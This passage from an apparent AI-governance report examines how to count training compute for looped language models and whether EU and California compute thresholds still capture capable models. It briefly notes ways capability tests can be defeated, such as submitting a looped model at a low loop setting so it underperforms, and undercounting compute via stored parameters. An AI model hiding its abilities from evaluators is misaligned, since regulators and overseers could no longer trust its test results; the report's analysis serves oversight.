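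The total is easier to estimate from the hardware. Raschka writes that Nvidia's chief executive said Astra was trained on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. A Blackwell GPU can perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 of them would perform 7.8 × 10^24 operations per day. A training run at that rate would pass the upper European threshold in a little over a day and California's threshold of 10^26 in 13 days. Ninety days of training would come to 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

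These numbers have wide margins of error. OpenAI may not have used every chip for the whole run, and it may have used some of them to generate text for reinforcement learning, which usually runs at a lower utilization. Chips also work faster in 8-bit or 4-bit formats. And a Grace Blackwell superchip contains two GPUs, so the number of GPUs would double if the figure referred to superchips. Still, even at the 18 percent utilization that Reflection reported for its Beam model, 100,000 GPUs would pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If Astra's training lasted a month or more on most of those chips, it is above both thresholds whether or not it loops its layers.

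The hardware method is most useful to outside estimators such as Epoch AI when a model's total is far above the European limit. At 70 times the limit, an uncertainty of a factor of two or three in utilization doesn't matter much. For a model the size of GLM-5.4, which could be on either side of 10^25, the same uncertainty would make the estimate useless for deciding its legal status.

Anyone who downloads the open weights of Inkling 2 Mini can add up the sizes of its matrices and find out whether 3.1 or 3.4 billion is the right number for text. The same will be possible for GLM-5.4 once Z.ai releases the weights, which Willison says the company plans to do after further safety work. Adding up the matrices would replace the assumption that active parameters are spread evenly across the layers, but the weights would still not reveal the gradient depth or the model's parents.

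A released model can also run more loops than it did in training. Thinking Machines Lab published a research version of its model with an adjustable loop count, and that version's scores on a test of serial reasoning kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had trained with. An outsider who saw it running ten loops and assumed it had trained with ten would count far too many training operations.

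Estimating a looped model's training compute from its benchmark results can give too low a figure. If an estimator infers that the model took about as much compute as ordinary models with similar scores, the result will be close to the equivalent-performance count, which for Huginn is less than a quarter of the operations executed. The method would be more accurate for a model with only two fully trained loops.

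### What developers would have to publish

Huginn's operation count fits on one line because its developers reported five numbers. A general record would need a few more, and it would need them separately for each stage of training, since loop settings, context length and number format can all change between stages. The items are:

- The number of parameters used once per token and the number in the recurrent block, with the input embedding and output matrix listed separately. For a mixture-of-experts model, these should be the active parameters in a single pass.
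- The average number of forward loops over all training tokens, not the default setting of the released model.
- The average number of loops that received gradients. Without it, Huginn's training compute could be anywhere from 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP, with gradients through one loop, to 2.4 × 10^23 with gradients through all 32.
- The number of tokens processed, including repeated text. For reinforcement learning and synthetic data, the record should give generated tokens separately from those used for updates.
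- The model that the developer started from, if any, and the compute behind it.
- The width, the number of layers and the context length, along with any attention work that later passes skip. These allow an outsider to calculate the cost of comparing tokens.
- A statement of whether the published total includes loops without gradients, activation recomputation and the optimizer's arithmetic.
- The type of chip, the chip-hours and the number format, which provide an independent check on the result.

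## Whether a training threshold still picks out the right models

An exact count is useful to a regulator only if training compute still indicates which models need attention. Researchers disagreed about this before looped models became common. Looping complicates the question further because developers can use compute on loops that improve a model very little, and users can sometimes run more loops on a finished model than its developer used in training.

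### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the main case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that more compute tends to lower a model's loss, that a lower loss tends to make the model more capable, and that more capable models tend to pose greater risks. None of these links is reliable, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a threshold only to decide which developers must notify a regulator and test their models. The test results would then determine which safety measures to require. US environmental regulators similarly do a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

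Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Heim and Koessler also consider it hard to evade, since using less compute produces a worse model "for a given model architecture and training algorithm".

Looping changes the architecture, so whether that last argument holds depends on how regulators count compute. Xiong and colleagues' two-loop models stored about a third fewer parameters than ordinary models trained with the same compute, and performed almost as well. A developer could therefore use looping to report about a third less compute with almost no loss in performance if regulators calculated compute from stored parameters, but not if they counted the operations performed in training.

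Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also defend thresholds in another study called *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Heim co-wrote both studies, so they aren't independent. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not every model above a fixed level of ability. They thought 10^25 FLOP would catch too many models and recommended raising the threshold to 10^26.

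Their advice on counting would not reliably catch a mistake with a looped model. They recommend 6ND in most cases, though they note that a parameter count is not enough for models that reuse parameters, such as image-recognition networks. If the 6ND result differs significantly from a hardware-based estimate, they recommend a more detailed calculation. They accept that the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. For the example model, 6ND with stored parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware records give 8.1 × 10^24, a factor of 2.25 that a regulator could easily attribute to normal uncertainty.

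### Whether compute still tracks capability

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. For instance, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 percent as many parameters. Hooker also points out that none of the policies includes an explanation for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

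That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is based on parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of text. Aya is also newer, so its lead could reflect progress over time. Compute could still be a good guide to which of this year's models are most capable.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes how image-recognition researchers, in less than a year, raised accuracy on a standard test from 81.8 to 84.4 percent while cutting the operations required by 42 percent, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion. These operation counts are far too small to be training totals and presumably refer to processing one image, so they are only indirect evidence about training compute.

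In another of their examples, a specialized model with 170 million parameters outlined objects in pictures more accurately than a general model from Google with 3 billion, scoring 81.7 against 73.4. If a small specialized model is dangerous, a threshold designed for large general-purpose models will miss it, however carefully the developer counts training compute. Gupta and colleagues want regulators to consider the training data as well as the model.

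Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and would leave part of that problem to other laws. They expect efficiency to improve gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold. Erben and colleagues add that the European Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. They also note that developers have tended to put efficiency gains into larger training runs, so the most capable models have continued to use the most compute.

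These replies are convincing for the largest models, but less so for abilities that only the largest models once had and that later take little compute to train. Erben and colleagues would mostly leave those abilities to other rules, since a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many harmless older models.

Even defenders of compute thresholds have become less confident that training compute tracks capability. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that DeepSeek had spent about 20 percent of R1's compute on post-training, and wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. They thought thresholds would stop working altogether if developers came to rely on improvements to existing models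 that took little compute, but they saw no sign of this yet.

More recent work criticizes thresholds but doesn't reject them. Ansari doubts that a fixed threshold can keep separating high-risk models from others when the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold rule imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model after training, but still considers training compute a useful first screen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure, since most risks increase gradually and a threshold needs a cutoff.

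Looping weakens the link between compute and capability only slightly when the number of loops is small. Using an operation count would overestimate the capability of some heavily looped models, but for a first filter that is a safer mistake than missing a capable model.

### Running more loops after release

Running a model with more loops after release uses more compute each time someone uses it but adds nothing to its training total. Using eight loops instead of four in the example model would nearly double the operations needed to generate a token, from 260 billion to 500 billion.

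Ordinary models can also use more compute after release, for example by writing longer chains of reasoning. Erben and colleagues leave this compute out of the threshold because the companies using a model decide how much to use. This reason is weaker for looping, because how the developer trains the model largely determines whether extra loops will help.

Prairie and colleagues found that they help very little once a model reaches the number of loops it trained with. They took their four looped models, which had 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and had trained with eight loops on average, and ran them with up to 16. At every size, the gains levelled off near eight. They also trained models of 140 and 370 million parameters with averages of 2 to 12 loops and tested them with up to 24. The loss followed this curve:

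L(T) = L_min + Z × e^(−z × T / μ)

T is the number of loops in the test, μ is the average number in training, and Z and z are fitted constants. L_min is the lowest loss the model can reach, which depends on the number of loops and the amount of text used in training. Running more loops after training brings the model closer to this minimum but can't lower it. The formula predicted the loss of models left out of the fit with an average error of 0.85 to 1.31 percent.

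The gains shrink quickly in the 140-million-parameter model, whose loss was 3.28 with one loop, 2.97 with four and 2.95 with eight. A curve of this form through those three points implies that all loops beyond eight would together lower the loss by only about 0.001.

*ARLoop* (November 2026) found the same limit with a different design. It trained models of two sizes with up to four loops and tested them with up to eight. Each new loop needs some additional parameters, and the models did not improve beyond four loops even when these parameters were trained specifically for the extra loops.

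However, loss may understate how much extra loops help, since the research model from Thinking Machines Lab kept improving at serial reasoning as it ran more loops, well beyond the number it trained with.

Some looped models keep working at much greater depths on simple tasks. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) tested models on a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change repeatedly according to a fixed rule. One looped design still worked at a depth of 60 in every training run. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) trained a looped block on graph problems, froze its weights and ran it for more loops on harder ones. The researchers proved that the block can solve every graph up to a difficulty that depends on how hard the training problems were and how many loops it trained with. Extra loops therefore help only within a limited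 range, and too many can make the answers worse.

These tests are narrow and use problems that a model can solve by repeating the same step. It is also unclear what the models learn from them. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) investigates why looped models fail at extreme loop counts, and whether a model that succeeds is carrying out the steps or reaching the answer another way.

So far, extra loops seem to be a small problem for training thresholds compared with other ways of improving a finished model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and suggest that regulators could allow a safety margin of about tenfold for future improvements. The gains reported from extra loops are all well below that margin, though no one has published a similar test on a very large model.

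### What each remedy would do with a looped model

The simplest remedy is a clearer counting rule from the Commission, stating that every pass through a layer counts, including passes without gradients. The example model's developer could then no longer defend the stored count. Hooker also asks for a more precise definition, because a vague one leaves loopholes. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition gives developers a reason to look for designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. A general rule to count all operations executed in training would be harder to get around than a special rule for loops, but it would not address improvements in efficiency.

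Regulators could instead use effective compute, which adjusts for those improvements by estimating how much compute an older reference method would have needed to reach the same performance. Looping alone would lower the example model's figure to about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, based on its loss-equivalent parameters. But if its developer also had better data and training methods that cut the compute needed to a third, the effective compute would be three times as high, about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold.

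Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. Researchers haven't agreed on which performance measure to use or when to apply it, and checking the result could require access to company secrets. The choice of measure matters especially for looped models, because looping seems to help reasoning more than it lowers the loss.

Capability tests would make the count irrelevant, since a looped model would face the same tests as any other. But developers can run them only once a model exists, and a model can fail a test despite having the ability, because of how the tester words the question or because the developer made it underperform. A developer could easily hide much of a looped model's ability by submitting it with a low loop setting. The smallest model that Prairie and colleagues tested scored only about half as well on Core with one loop as with eight. The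 tester should therefore try several settings, including some above the default. Such testing would fit the two-stage system that Heim and Koessler propose, in which compute determines who has to run the tests.

A limit on training cost would automatically include the cost of every loop, but it could also apply to models that are below the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about 7 million dollars, assuming 1.80 dollars per hour for an H100. At that hourly price, the example model's 5.7 million GPU-hours would cost about 10 million dollars, so a 7-million-dollar limit would apply to it even though its compute is below 10^25 operations. This happens because 7 million dollars buys enough chip time for 10^25 operations only if the chips run at about 72 percent of their peak speed, and the example assumes 40 percent.

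Erben and colleagues see other difficulties with a cost limit. It is unclear whether salaries and failed experiments should count, and a fixed budget buys more training each year as compute prices fall. They think such a limit is feasible but see little advantage over counting operations.

A revenue limit, like the one New York adopted in place of its cost test, does not depend on the model's design, so looping would not affect whether the law covered a company. Such a limit protects small companies from the cost of compliance, but on its own it would miss a capable model from a well-funded start-up with few sales. It works better alongside a compute threshold.

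The last option is to revise the threshold regularly. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it every six months, and calculate that each review should allow for training compute to double before the next. At their proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the example model would be far below the limit however its compute is counted, and so would GLM-5.4. The counting problem would then affect larger looped models instead.

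Some proposals would adjust the threshold automatically. Hooker suggests setting it at a percentile of the models released each year, and basing it on several measures of performance instead of compute alone. Another approach is to keep it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. A counting error by that run's developer would then change the threshold for every other developer. If the run used 10^27 operations to train a looped model but the developer reported half that, the threshold would fall from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25.

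### How long a counting error matters

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that developers would spend on training, and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Their median forecasts, which count all models released by the end of each year, are:

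| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 |

Kumar and Manning's 90 percent range for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 is 103 to 306. The forecast covers models worldwide, including some that the EU's rules won't apply to, but it probably misses some lesser-known models because its data come from a list of notable ones. The method's ranges included the actual numbers for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning used data from those years to build the method. Erben and colleagues projected the number for three dates up to August 2026, and their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models.

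If every developer reported half of its true compute, the 10^25 threshold would catch only models above 2 × 10^25. Interpolating between the two columns gives about 130 to 140 such models at the end of 2028, compared with 165 above 10^25. With correct counting, the regulator's list would reach that length between about April and June 2028, so underreporting would put it six to eight months behind. In practice the effect would be smaller, because most models aren't looped. If a fifth of the models near the threshold were looped and undercounted by half, the list would omit about six models.

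The delay is similar for a single developer. The compute used for leading models has grown four- to fivefold per year, so a company that keeps pace doubles its compute in five to six months. If a counting error keeps one of its models below the threshold, the next will probably be above it. The delay would be longer if growth slowed, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts it will. If compute only doubled each year, a factor-of-two error would last a year. Larger errors also last longer. Huginn's stored count is too low by a factor of 8.5, which would take about 17 months to make up if compute grew 4.5-fold a year.

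However, a model that a counting error keeps off the list stays off it, because its training total doesn't grow once its developer stops training it. A company that keeps training models of about the same size, perhaps because they have to fit on a laptop, might never cross the threshold if their compute is undercounted. Most such models would be far behind the leading ones, and the Commission could still designate any that proved unusually capable.
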